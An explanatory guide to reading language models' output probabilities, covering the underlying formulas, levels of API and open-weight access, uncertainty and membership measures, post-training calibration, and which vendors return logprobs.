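# Open-weight and API-only language models for research that needs full output probability distributions

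## What a language model's output distribution is and who can see it

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next piece. A decoding procedure picks one piece, and the program repeats the calculation with that piece added to the end. Users normally see only the chosen pieces. Much research on model uncertainty uses the probabilities to measure how probable the chosen text was, what else the model might have written, and how far two models differ on the same input.

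Whether a researcher can read a model's output probabilities depends on who runs the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights) of an open-weight model, and whoever runs it can read every number it computes. An API-only model stays on a company's servers. Outsiders send it requests through an application programming interface (API), and the company decides what to return, which may be text alone or text with a few of the largest probabilities.

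### From text to probabilities

A model's vocabulary is the complete set of tokens, or pieces of text, that it uses. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) explains that developers learn the vocabulary from a body of training text, where frequent sequences become single tokens and rare ones stay split into short pieces. Somide lists vocabularies of roughly 100,000 tokens for GPT-4, 151,000 for Qwen 3, 200,000 for GPT-5 and 262,000 for Gemma 4. Older vocabularies were smaller. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) gives 32,000 tokens for Llama 2, from July 2023. It also shows that vocabulary size hardly depends on model size, with 151,936 tokens for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 152,064 for the one with 72 billion.

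A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, and the same word can appear as more than one token, which can mislead anyone reading raw output. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived tutorial, the three most likely continuations of "My least favorite TV" include "show" twice, with probabilities of 56.18% and 0.03%. These are different tokens that look the same in print, probably because one begins with a space. A researcher who needs the word's probability has to add the two probabilities.

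Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, set out the last steps of the calculation. The model first turns the text so far into a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers. It multiplies that list by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row yields one number, the token's logit. A logit is a raw score and can be positive or negative. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities:

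$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 spreads it more evenly.

A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. A logprob of 0 means certainty, −0.69 means one chance in two, and −4.6 means one in a hundred. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, define logprobs at $T=1$, whatever temperature the decoding procedure uses to pick tokens. At that temperature

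$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

so a logprob is just the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at that position.

The probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on all the text before it, so its logprob is the sum of theirs. The preceding text can include text that the user never sees. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out that most closed chat products put undocumented instructions before the user's prompt, and those instructions also shift the distribution.

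### An example with five tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only five tokens and the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The logits below are invented, and the temperature is 1.

| Token | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability | Logprob | Share of entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 54.60 | 0.636 | −0.45 | 0.288 |
| Sydney | 3 | 20.09 | 0.234 | −1.45 | 0.340 |
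| Melbourne | 2 | 7.39 | 0.086 | −2.45 | 0.211 |
| a | 1 | 2.72 | 0.032 | −3.45 | 0.109 |
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.012 | −4.45 | 0.052 |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 85.79, gives the probabilities. The probability of "Canberra" would rise to 0.86 at a temperature of 0.5 and fall to 0.43 at a temperature of 2.

The last column leads to token entropy, the entropy of the full distribution at one position:

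$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Researchers use entropy to measure how undecided the model is about the next token. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely, when it equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size. That maximum is 1.61 nats for five tokens and 12.2 nats for the 201,088 tokens that OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives for its open-weight models. Natural logarithms give nats, but some papers, such as *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), use base 2 and report bits; one bit is 0.69 nats. In the example, the entropy is 1.00 nats, and the three least likely tokens contribute 37% of it although they have only 13% of the probability.

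A reader who receives only the top two tokens sees "Canberra" at −0.45 and "Sydney" at −1.45. The reader can work out by subtraction that the tail mass, the total probability of everything outside the list, is 0.13, but can't tell from the list which tokens share that 0.13 or how evenly.

Published work handles the missing probability in at least two ways. *EAGer* (2025) rescales the listed probabilities to sum to 1, which turns the pair into 0.73 and 0.27 and gives an entropy of 0.58 nats. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) keeps the listed values and assigns the missing probability to an extra "other" token, which gives 0.89 nats. Both figures are below the full distribution's entropy of 1.00 nats. The second method never overestimates the entropy, because splitting "other" into the tokens it stands for can only add entropy.

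Real output has the same gap, though it is often smaller. In an OpenAI tutorial, GPT-4o mini classifies a headline about a tennis champion's orchestra debut, and the top two tokens are "Art" at 97.23% and "Sports" at 1.39%. The output doesn't show how the other 1.38% is distributed. That is about as much probability as "Sports" has, and it could belong to one token or be spread over thousands.

### Comparing two distributions, and comparing confidence with the truth

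Entropy describes one distribution. Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two over the same vocabulary:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far one model's predictions are from another's, such as a compressed model's from the original's. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and the order matters. If $P$ is the example at temperature 1 and $Q$ is the same example at temperature 2, then $D(P\|Q)$ is 0.12 nats and $D(Q\|P)$ is 0.15 nats. If $Q$ gives a token zero probability and $P$ does not, $D(P\|Q)$ is infinite, so a researcher cannot simply write zeros for the tokens that an API left out.

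Expected calibration error needs something that neither formula above contains, namely the right answers. Liang and colleagues give the usual form. Sort $n$ answers into $M$ equal-width bins by the model's confidence in each, and then compare average confidence with accuracy, bin by bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Researchers use expected calibration error to check whether answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Suppose 60 answers have an average confidence of 0.95 and 51 of them are right, while 40 answers have an average confidence of 0.65 and 24 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, and their average, weighted by the number of answers, is 0.08. A low error does not make a confidence score useful, though. Liang and colleagues note that a model that gave its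 overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer would have an error of zero, but its scores would not help anyone tell good answers from bad.

### Four levels of access

How much of this a researcher can compute depends on what the model's operator hands over.

1. Text only. The researcher sends a prompt and gets words back. Probabilities have to come from asking many times and counting, and a hundred samples say little about anything rarer than one in a hundred.
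2. Logprobs of the generated tokens, with the top k. The response includes the logprob of each token the model wrote and of the k most probable tokens at that position. Where Chauvin and colleagues found endpoints that return such lists, k was between 5 and 20. Twenty tokens are about 0.01% of a 200,000-token vocabulary.
3. Probabilities of any text the researcher supplies. The model writes nothing; it scores a given text, token by token.
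4. The full distribution, with the model's internals. The researcher can read every logit at every position, and also the hidden states and the gradients (how the output would respond to small changes in the parameters).

A top-k list may not include the probabilities needed to score a given text. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and stuffs an old sweater as a substitute. A model with some grasp of the physical world should assign a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water" as the filling. Testing this requires the probabilities of both words, but neither may be among the top twenty. Prompting the model is not an equivalent test. Asking it which of two sentences is grammatical, for example, tests its ability to answer questions about language, and earlier work cited by Michaelov and colleagues suggests that this favours larger and more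 heavily fine-tuned models. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) faces the same limitation. Its method scores supplied statements by their surprisal (the logprob with its sign reversed), so it is most directly usable on open-weight models. For closed models, it suggests prompting or repeated sampling, which are less efficient than a single pass.

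Someone who can score any text could in principle rebuild the full distribution by scoring every token in the vocabulary. At one token per request, that would take about 200,000 requests for a single position, and it still wouldn't reveal the hidden states.

Most of the literature uses other names for these levels, and uses them inconsistently. Liang and colleagues and *GENUINE* (2025) call token probabilities grey-box access and hidden states white-box access. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) classifies token probabilities as white-box. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues use grey-box to cover logprobs, logits, some internal activations and even fine-tuning on custom data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats logprob access as a separate type. A reader who finds "grey-box"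 in a methods section therefore still has to check whether the researchers had five values per position or two hundred thousand.

Companies have a commercial reason to withhold logprobs. Charnock and colleagues list the risk that outsiders will use them to work out a model's size and architecture, and Chauvin and colleagues cite work that has already used them to extract one model's hidden dimension and final projection layer.

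Some closed models once offered more access. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 (2021) let outsiders obtain probabilities for tokens they chose, although neither company published the weights. Michaelov and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they knew of no closed model that had offered this since.

### What "open" covers, and what a model name refers to

Open weights give a researcher the fourth level of access, but they do not show how the model was trained. Michaelov and colleagues define an open-weight model as one that comes with complete weights, its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to compute the full distribution for any input. A smaller group of models, including Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, also comes with training data, training code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training).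 This material helps researchers study why a model assigns the probabilities it does, or check whether its training data included the test questions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls access to this kind of information "outside-the-box" access.

A host is a company that runs a model, either its own or an open-weight one, and sells access to it. An endpoint is one model served by one host under one name. That name may refer to a snapshot, which is a dated version that the company says it will not replace, or it may be an alias, which the company can point to a newer version at any time. Michaelov and colleagues count three dated versions of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024, and note that the default can change with each release. Two researchers who both report using "GPT-4o" may therefore have measured different distributions.

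Even with a snapshot, users have only the provider's promise that the model won't change. Weights on a researcher's own disk stay the same until somebody changes the file. Running the same open-weight model on a rented endpoint removes that guarantee, because the host might quietly substitute a version with lower numerical precision to save money, as Chauvin and colleagues warn.

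## Deciding how much of the distribution a study needs

A study that needs full distributions is limited to models whose weights someone on the team can run, but many uncertainty measures don't need full distributions. The measure's formula determines how much of the distribution is needed, so it makes sense to choose the measure before the model. The table sorts common measures by the minimum access needed to compute them.

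| Measure | What the researcher needs | Least access |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The confidence the model writes when asked | Text only |
| Agreement | The share of sampled answers that match the most common one | Text only |
| Semantic entropy from counts | Sampled answers, grouped by meaning | Text only |
| Sequence probability | The logprob of each token in the response | Logprobs of generated tokens |
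| Perplexity of a response | The same logprobs, averaged | Logprobs of generated tokens |
| Semantic entropy weighted by probability | Sampled answers with their logprobs | Logprobs of generated tokens |
| Surprisal of a given text | The logprob of each token in that text | Scoring a given text |
| Comparison of fixed alternatives | The logprob of each alternative | Scoring a given text |
| Probability of a specified rare output | The logprob of each token in that output | Scoring a given text |
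| Entropy calibration | Logprobs of the model's own text and of human text | Scoring a given text |
| Token entropy at one position | Every token's probability | Full distribution |
| Divergence between two models or prompts at one position | Every token's probability, twice | Full distribution |
| Min-K%++ | Every token's probability at each position of a given text | Full distribution |
| Energy scores | Every token's logit | Full distribution, as raw logits |

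A top-k list can sometimes substitute for a higher level. If a study compares the ratings 1 to 5 and all five are among the twenty tokens returned, the list contains everything the comparison needs. Some scores are also defined using only the top of the distribution. The token uncertainty score in *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, uses the k most likely tokens, so a list of that length is enough to compute it exactly. A study that uses such a score should not call it entropy, because token entropy is a different quantity.

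### Measures built from the model's own answers

Stated confidence and agreement need no formula beyond counting, and their cost and accuracy are a matter for the section on substitutes. With the logprobs of the generated tokens, a researcher can also compute how probable a response $y$ of $T$ tokens was, given the prompt $x$, and its perplexity:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

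Sequence probability falls as a response gets longer, even when perplexity stays the same. If every token has probability 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 40-token response has a probability of 0.015, but both have a perplexity of 1.11. A study that ranks answers by sequence probability will therefore partly rank them by length.

Neither number separates doubt about the answer from doubt about the wording. Semantic entropy is an attempt to do that. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, sampled ten answers to each question and used a second language model to group them. Two answers went into the same group if each implied the other in the context of the question. The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum over the answers $s$ that express it, and semantic entropy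 is the entropy over meanings:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x)$$

In practice, researchers use the sampled answers in place of all possible ones and rescale the group probabilities to sum to 1. A simpler version ignores the logprobs and sets each meaning's probability to its share of the samples. Suppose ten answers to a question about Australia's capital are all worded differently, and six mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. The entropy over meanings is 0.90 nats, while the entropy over strings is 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers, which would make the model look completely undecided.

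Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five question sets with open-weight chat and instruction-tuned models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one; guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping. GPT-4 did not expose probabilities at the time, so they had to use counts for it. On the open-weight models, where they could run both versions, the counts did about as well as the probabilities, so this measure loses very little without logprobs. At any level of access, it misses errors that a model makes every time, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero.

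Later comparisons have been less favorable to semantic entropy. Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, measured AUROCs between 0.518 and 0.679 for it on five question sets with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, proposed a score that uses only the sequence probabilities of the most likely sampled answers, without grouping them by meaning. On trivia questions with Gemma-7B, their score reached 0.841, compared with 0.690 for semantic entropy. That comparison isn't quite fair, because they drew the answers for semantic entropy with diverse beam search, which favors candidates that differ from one another, whereas the original method samples at random. They also tuned a threshold in their own score for each model and question set.

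*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) offers a comparison that is more trustworthy in one respect, because people judged whether the answers were correct. It covers seven measures on twelve combinations of model and question set, using small Llama and Qwen models. Semantic entropy never came first. In six combinations, the best measure needed only text. Stated confidence won three of these, and the share of sampled answers that did not contradict the response won the other three. Sequence probability, its length-normalised version and the probability the model gives to its answer being true split the remaining six. Each combination had only 100 questions, so the exact order is uncertain, but there is no sign in these results that using more of the distribution makes a measure better.

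Ilia and Aziz also found that the ranking depends on how the answers are marked. When they replaced human judgements with poor automatic ones, the best measure often fell to between fourth and sixth place. They surveyed 61 published papers that used automatic marking, and only 14 had checked it against human judgements. A reader comparing AUROCs across papers should look at how the answers were marked before looking at the access level.

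### Measures that score text the researcher supplies

Measuring surprisal, the negative logprob, requires scoring the text because the model may never write it. The pillow test in the last section compared the surprisal of "leaves" with that of "water".

*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* extends that test from pairs to rating scales. The prompt describes a scale, for instance how ecological the entity "spring" is from 1 to 9 in a sentence about a compressed spring, and stops just before the number. One pass through the model gives the surprisal of every rating. The rating with the lowest surprisal counts as the model's answer. For uncertainty, the method rescales the probabilities of the listed alternatives $A$ to sum to 1 and takes the entropy of the result:

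$$P_A(a_i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in A} e^{z_j}}, \qquad H_A = -\sum_{i \in A} P_A(a_i) \log P_A(a_i)$$

Logprobs work as well as logits here because the constant that separates them cancels. Across 90 entities, the ratings from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model differed from those one researcher expected by an average of 1.43 points, and the ratings from a 3-billion-parameter model differed by 2.95. In a second test, which required distinguishing causal statements from others, the instruction-tuned 14-billion-parameter model averaged 77.2% accuracy and the 3-billion-parameter one 53.3%. Since 63 of the 100 statements were not causal, answering "not causal" every time would have scored 63%.

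The rescaling also hides how much total probability the alternatives had before it. If the five ratings on a scale together hold 2% of the probability, because the model was about to write a word instead of a number, $H_A$ can be the same as if they held 98%. A study of this type should report that total. It should also add up the probabilities of the variants of each answer, such as a digit with and without a leading space.

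Entropy calibration combines scoring with the model's own samples. It asks whether a model is as uncertain when it writes as it ought to be, given how well it predicts human text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare two averages, where $\hat{p}$ is the model and $p^*$ is the distribution of human text:

$$H(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{Y} \sim \hat{p}}\left[-\log \hat{p}(\hat{Y})\right], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*}\left[-\log \hat{p}(Y)\right]$$

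The left side is the average surprisal of text the model generates, and the right side, the log loss, is the average surprisal of text that people wrote. The two are equal for a calibrated model. The left side can be computed from the logprobs of the generated tokens and the right side by scoring the human-written text, so the comparison doesn't require token entropies, despite its name.

Cao and colleagues tested 19 base models, which have had only the initial training on text, from four open-weight families ranging from 0.41 to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, stories and programs, with 5,000 examples per setting. Log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the models' own text kept rising, which fits the idea that a model strays further once its own odd choices become part of its input. Larger models did little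 better on articles and stories, and moderately better on code. The researchers fitted a power law to the gap between entropy and log loss, and note that with an exponent of −0.10, closing nine tenths of the gap would take ten billion times as much data. A study restricted to logprobs of generated text would have shown the rise in entropy, but would have had no human baseline to compare it with.

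### Rare outputs

Some safety questions concern outputs that a model almost never produces, and sampling is impractical for these. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million output, a researcher has to draw about three million responses. But scoring a specific output takes only a single pass. For example, an output of ten tokens, each with probability 0.25, has a probability of about one in a million, which the researcher can calculate from the ten logprobs. A top-k list is a poor replacement because if any of the ten tokens is outside the list, the researcher can only put an upper limit on the output's probability.

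*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such small probabilities to predict the worst case in a large set of prompts from a much smaller one. A developer might test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to people who will send millions. For each test prompt, the researchers computed the probability $p$ that the model would give a specific harmful answer and converted it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly with that score. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

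The study used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 new prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That is useful for a first warning, but a factor of ten is a large error when the decision is close. The method also requires measuring small probabilities. If a researcher estimates $p$ by sampling and sees no harmful answer, the estimate is zero, for which $\psi$ has no finite value.

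Most of Jones's team worked at Anthropic, and they studied Anthropic's own models, including base versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. An outsider who wants to repeat the work on a closed model would need an API that returns the probability of text the researcher supplies, and Michaelov and colleagues knew of no current API that does this. The probability of one exact wording also understates the risk, because a model is much more likely to give the same information in some wording than in that exact one. Jones and colleagues therefore also used sampling to check how often the information appeared in any wording.

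A related problem arises when only rare prompts produce the output of interest. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice, for frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method needs the model's weights because it searches the internal activations for states that would produce the token. They have tried it only on models with one, two and four layers.

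### Measures that need every token

Token entropy at a position is a sum over the whole vocabulary, so computing it exactly requires the full distribution. An average over many positions is easier to estimate. If a model samples at temperature 1 with no cut-off, the surprisal of the sampled token equals the token entropy on average. In the five-token example from the last section, the surprisal is 0.45 with probability 0.636, 1.45 with probability 0.234, and so on, which averages 1.00 nats. A single draw has a standard deviation of 0.87, so it is a poor estimate of the entropy at its own position, but the mean of 10,000 independent draws would be accurate to about 0.01. A researcher can estimate Kullback–Leibler divergence in the same way, by sampling from one model, scoring the samples with the other and averaging the difference in logprobs, provided the two models share a vocabulary.

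A study needs the full distribution when it requires values at individual positions. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), for example, treats uncertainty as a series along the text a model writes while working out an answer. It finds stretches where correct and incorrect attempts differ on average, although the two overlap. With only one sampled surprisal per position, noise would hide that difference in any single attempt.

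The same work describes self-certainty, a score based on the divergence between the model's distribution and a uniform one. The order of the two matters a great deal for access. The divergence from the model's distribution $P$ to the uniform distribution $U$ over $V$ tokens is

$$D(P \,\|\, U) = \log V - H(P),$$

which is just entropy turned upside down, and the likeliest tokens dominate it. In the other order,

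$$D(U \,\|\, P) = -\log V - \frac{1}{V}\sum_i \log p_i,$$

every token has the same weight $1/V$. With a vocabulary of 200,000, the twenty most likely tokens then make up one ten-thousandth of the weight, and a top-20 list says almost nothing about the score.

Min-K%++ uses the full distribution for a different purpose. It is a membership test: given a text, it tries to tell whether the text was in the model's training data. The older Min-K% averages the logprobs of the least likely tokens in the text, on the idea that a text the model has seen contains fewer big surprises. That takes scoring and nothing else. Min-K%++ first adjusts each token for the alternatives at its position, with the formula that *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives:

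$$z_t = \frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logprob under the model's own distribution at that position. Since $\mu_t$ is the negative of the token entropy, the numerator is entropy minus surprisal, which is how much less surprising the actual token was than the model's typical choice. The test averages $z_t$ over the K% of tokens where it is lowest. *Gap-K%* (2026) explains that the adjustment is used because training should make a token in the training data more probable than the other candidates.

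If the text in the five-token example continues with "Sydney", $z_t$ is $(-1.45 + 1.00)/0.87$, or −0.52. A researcher who had only the top two tokens and rescaled their probabilities would get −1.65, so this measure belongs at the bottom of the table.

It is hard to judge from membership tests whether the extra access helps, because a benchmark can easily make these tests look better than they are. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced Min-K%, reports an average AUC of 0.72 (the same measure as AUROC, here the chance of ranking a training text above a non-training text). But Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, point out that its benchmark used texts from before 2017 as members and from after 2023 as non-members, so a test could succeed by detecting the date. They built a benchmark from the open training data of OLMo 2, matching the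 two groups on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. A classifier that saw only the texts, with no access to a model, scored 0.50 on it, the same as chance, so the wording alone does not reveal membership.

On those texts, averaged over four model sizes, Min-K%++, which needs full distributions, scored 0.56. Plain perplexity scored 0.65, Min-K% scored 0.66, and dividing a text's log loss by its compressed file size, which needs only scoring, scored 0.68. These results give a researcher planning a membership study little reason to insist on full distributions, and some reason to doubt membership inference altogether, since a score of 0.5 is chance.

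A study that plans to use energy scores has to save the logits themselves. These scores use the quantity $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is subtracted from each logit to get its logprob. Adding 10 to every logit raises this quantity by 10 but leaves every probability unchanged, so it can't be recovered even from a complete list of 200,000 logprobs.

### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write a reasoning trace, a stretch of intermediate text, before the answer. The distribution at the answer token then depends on the trace that came before it. Over all traces $c$ that the model might write for a question $q$, the probability of an answer $a$ is a mixture, which *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) writes as a sum over continuations:

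$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, c)$$

Take a model that can write only two traces. It writes the first 60% of the time and then gives answer A a probability of 0.99. It writes the second 40% of the time and then gives answer B a probability of 0.99. The remaining 0.01 goes to the other answer in each case. A researcher who runs the model once and reads the full distribution at the answer token finds an entropy of

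$$-0.99 \log 0.99 - 0.01 \log 0.01 \approx 0.06 \text{ nats},$$

whichever trace came up. But the probability of A over both traces is $0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.598$, that of B is 0.402, and the entropy over answers is about 0.67 nats. The model is close to undecided between two answers, and at the answer token it looks almost certain.

The missing 0.62 nats come from the choice of trace. If there were only two traces, a researcher could find the token where they diverge and read the uncertainty there. A real model can produce too many traces to list, many of them worded differently but reaching the same conclusion, so the researcher has to sample. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) makes the same distinction: the uncertainty that matters is over answers after summing across traces, and one completion shows only one trace. Full access helps a little with the sampling,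 since the researcher can average the answer's probability over the sampled traces instead of counting answers. In this example, that reduces the variance of the estimate by about 4%, because nearly all of the noise comes from which traces are sampled.

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on questions about images. When the models answered directly, scores based on the probabilities of the answer tokens were often the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones. When the models reasoned first, those scores were worse at this, even where accuracy rose. The drop was larger for a model trained to reason than for one only prompted to. In one example, the model's confidence climbs steadily while its reasoning moves toward a wrong answer. Agreement among ten sampled answers, which can be measured from text alone,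 stayed reliable and often improved.

The problem is easy to miss in one of the failing measures, which averages the surprisal of answers from several sampled responses and so resembles a measure of disagreement. Each answer's surprisal is conditional on its own trace, so the average doesn't capture disagreement between traces. In the two-trace example, it is 0.06 nats however many samples the researcher takes.

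### Whether probabilities still mean anything after post-training

Nearly everyone uses models that have gone through post-training, in which developers adjust a base model with example answers, human preferences or automatic rewards. A sceptic may argue that this makes studying their output distributions pointless. On this view, a base model's probabilities are predictions about text, but a post-trained model's probabilities reflect whatever earned a reward, so researchers can't treat them as degrees of belief even with access to the full distribution.

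There is a good theoretical reason to worry that training on rewards distorts a model's probabilities. The loss in the first stage of training is surprisal, which penalizes misplaced confidence. Suppose a model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.7 in cases where that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696 nats, and lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673, so training pushes the probability towards the correct value. Now suppose training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.54 at a probability of 0.7 and 0.60 at a probability of 1.0. Training then pushes the model to give the likelier answer every time, and its probabilities no longer show that the other answer is right in 40% of cases.

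Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this in more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models. They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether the share of answers in the largest group matched how often that group was right. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were almost always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. The post-trained versions were often miscalibrated, mostly through overconfidence.

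Calibration depended on the type of post-training. In a fairly clean comparison of three models from the Mistral-7B family, the base model and a version trained on example answers, using the same loss as pretraining, were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between pairs of answers. Reasoning also worsened calibration. Base models that reasoned through maths problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

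Two other results support this. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, lowered the entropy of generated text and raised the log loss on human text. The largest models had too much entropy before tuning and too little afterward. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the answers of Llama 2's chat version depended more on how a question was phrased than those of Llama 2 itself. A probability measured on a post-trained model with one wording of a prompt may therefore not hold for another.

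A 0.8 from a post-trained model doesn't mean an 80% chance of being correct unless somebody has checked that model on similar questions. The scores can still be useful for ranking answers, because overconfidence can push them all upwards without changing their order, and AUROC measures only their order. The models on which Farquhar and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.790 were all post-trained. So were those in the image study, where answer-token probabilities ranked answers well until reasoning was added. Using probabilities to pick out the answers a person should check is therefore easier to justify than reporting them as odds.

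For questions about calibrated belief, a base model answering directly is the better choice, and open-weight families such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 include base versions. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so a researcher working with a newer one should repeat the check. Other studies measure the distribution itself rather than treating the probabilities as beliefs. For example, they may measure how far a compressed model has drifted from the original, or whether an endpoint still serves the same model as last month. Post-training doesn't affect the validity of these measurements.

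## Checking what a closed model's API returns

In late 2026, the strongest closed models mostly return only text. OpenAI and Google returned logprobs from earlier models but withdrew them from newer ones, and Anthropic has never returned them. Some cheaper and older models still return a top-k list of logprobs, though often only under settings that change how the model answers. A researcher who needs more than text should check the exact model, host and settings before designing a study around them.

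### Access by company and model

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) is the newest broad survey. It compared logprobs with stated confidence, which required finding out which models return logprobs. For the latest OpenAI models, the main evidence is OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) and its migration guide, *Using GPT-6*. For Google, it is an August 2026 reply to a question on the company's developer forum by J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*. The rows for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral are based on a 2025 survey by Chauvin and colleagues and are the most likely to be out of date.

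"Effort" in the table is reasoning effort, an OpenAI setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. At "none", it answers directly.

| Model | Logprobs | Largest k | Condition | Scores a supplied text | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes | 20 | None known | Partly | Hsiao, September 2026 |
| OpenAI o1, GPT-5 | No | – | – | No | Hsiao, September 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1 | Yes | At least 5 | Effort "none" | Partly | User tests, March 2026 |
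| OpenAI GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Yes | 5, or 20 in one test of GPT-5.4 | Effort "none" | Partly | Hsiao; user tests, March 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Implied | Not stated | Effort "none" | Partly, if so | OpenAI, late 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | – | – | No | OpenAI, late 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | Probably not | – | – | No | Directory listing, November 2026 |
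| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | Unconfirmed | – | – | Unconfirmed | – |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Yes, with interruptions | 20 | Depends on the interface | Partly | Hsiao; J_Kvt, August 2026 |
| Google Gemini 3, 3.1 and 3.6 | No | – | – | No | Reply to J_Kvt, August 2026 |
| Google Gemini 4 | Unconfirmed | – | – | Unconfirmed | – |
| Anthropic Claude, all models | No | – | – | No | Hsiao, September 2026 |
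| xAI Grok | Yes | 8 | None known | Partly | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, from DeepSeek | Yes | 20 | None known | Partly | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| Mistral's open-weight models, on other hosts | Yes | Depends on the host | None known | Partly | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |

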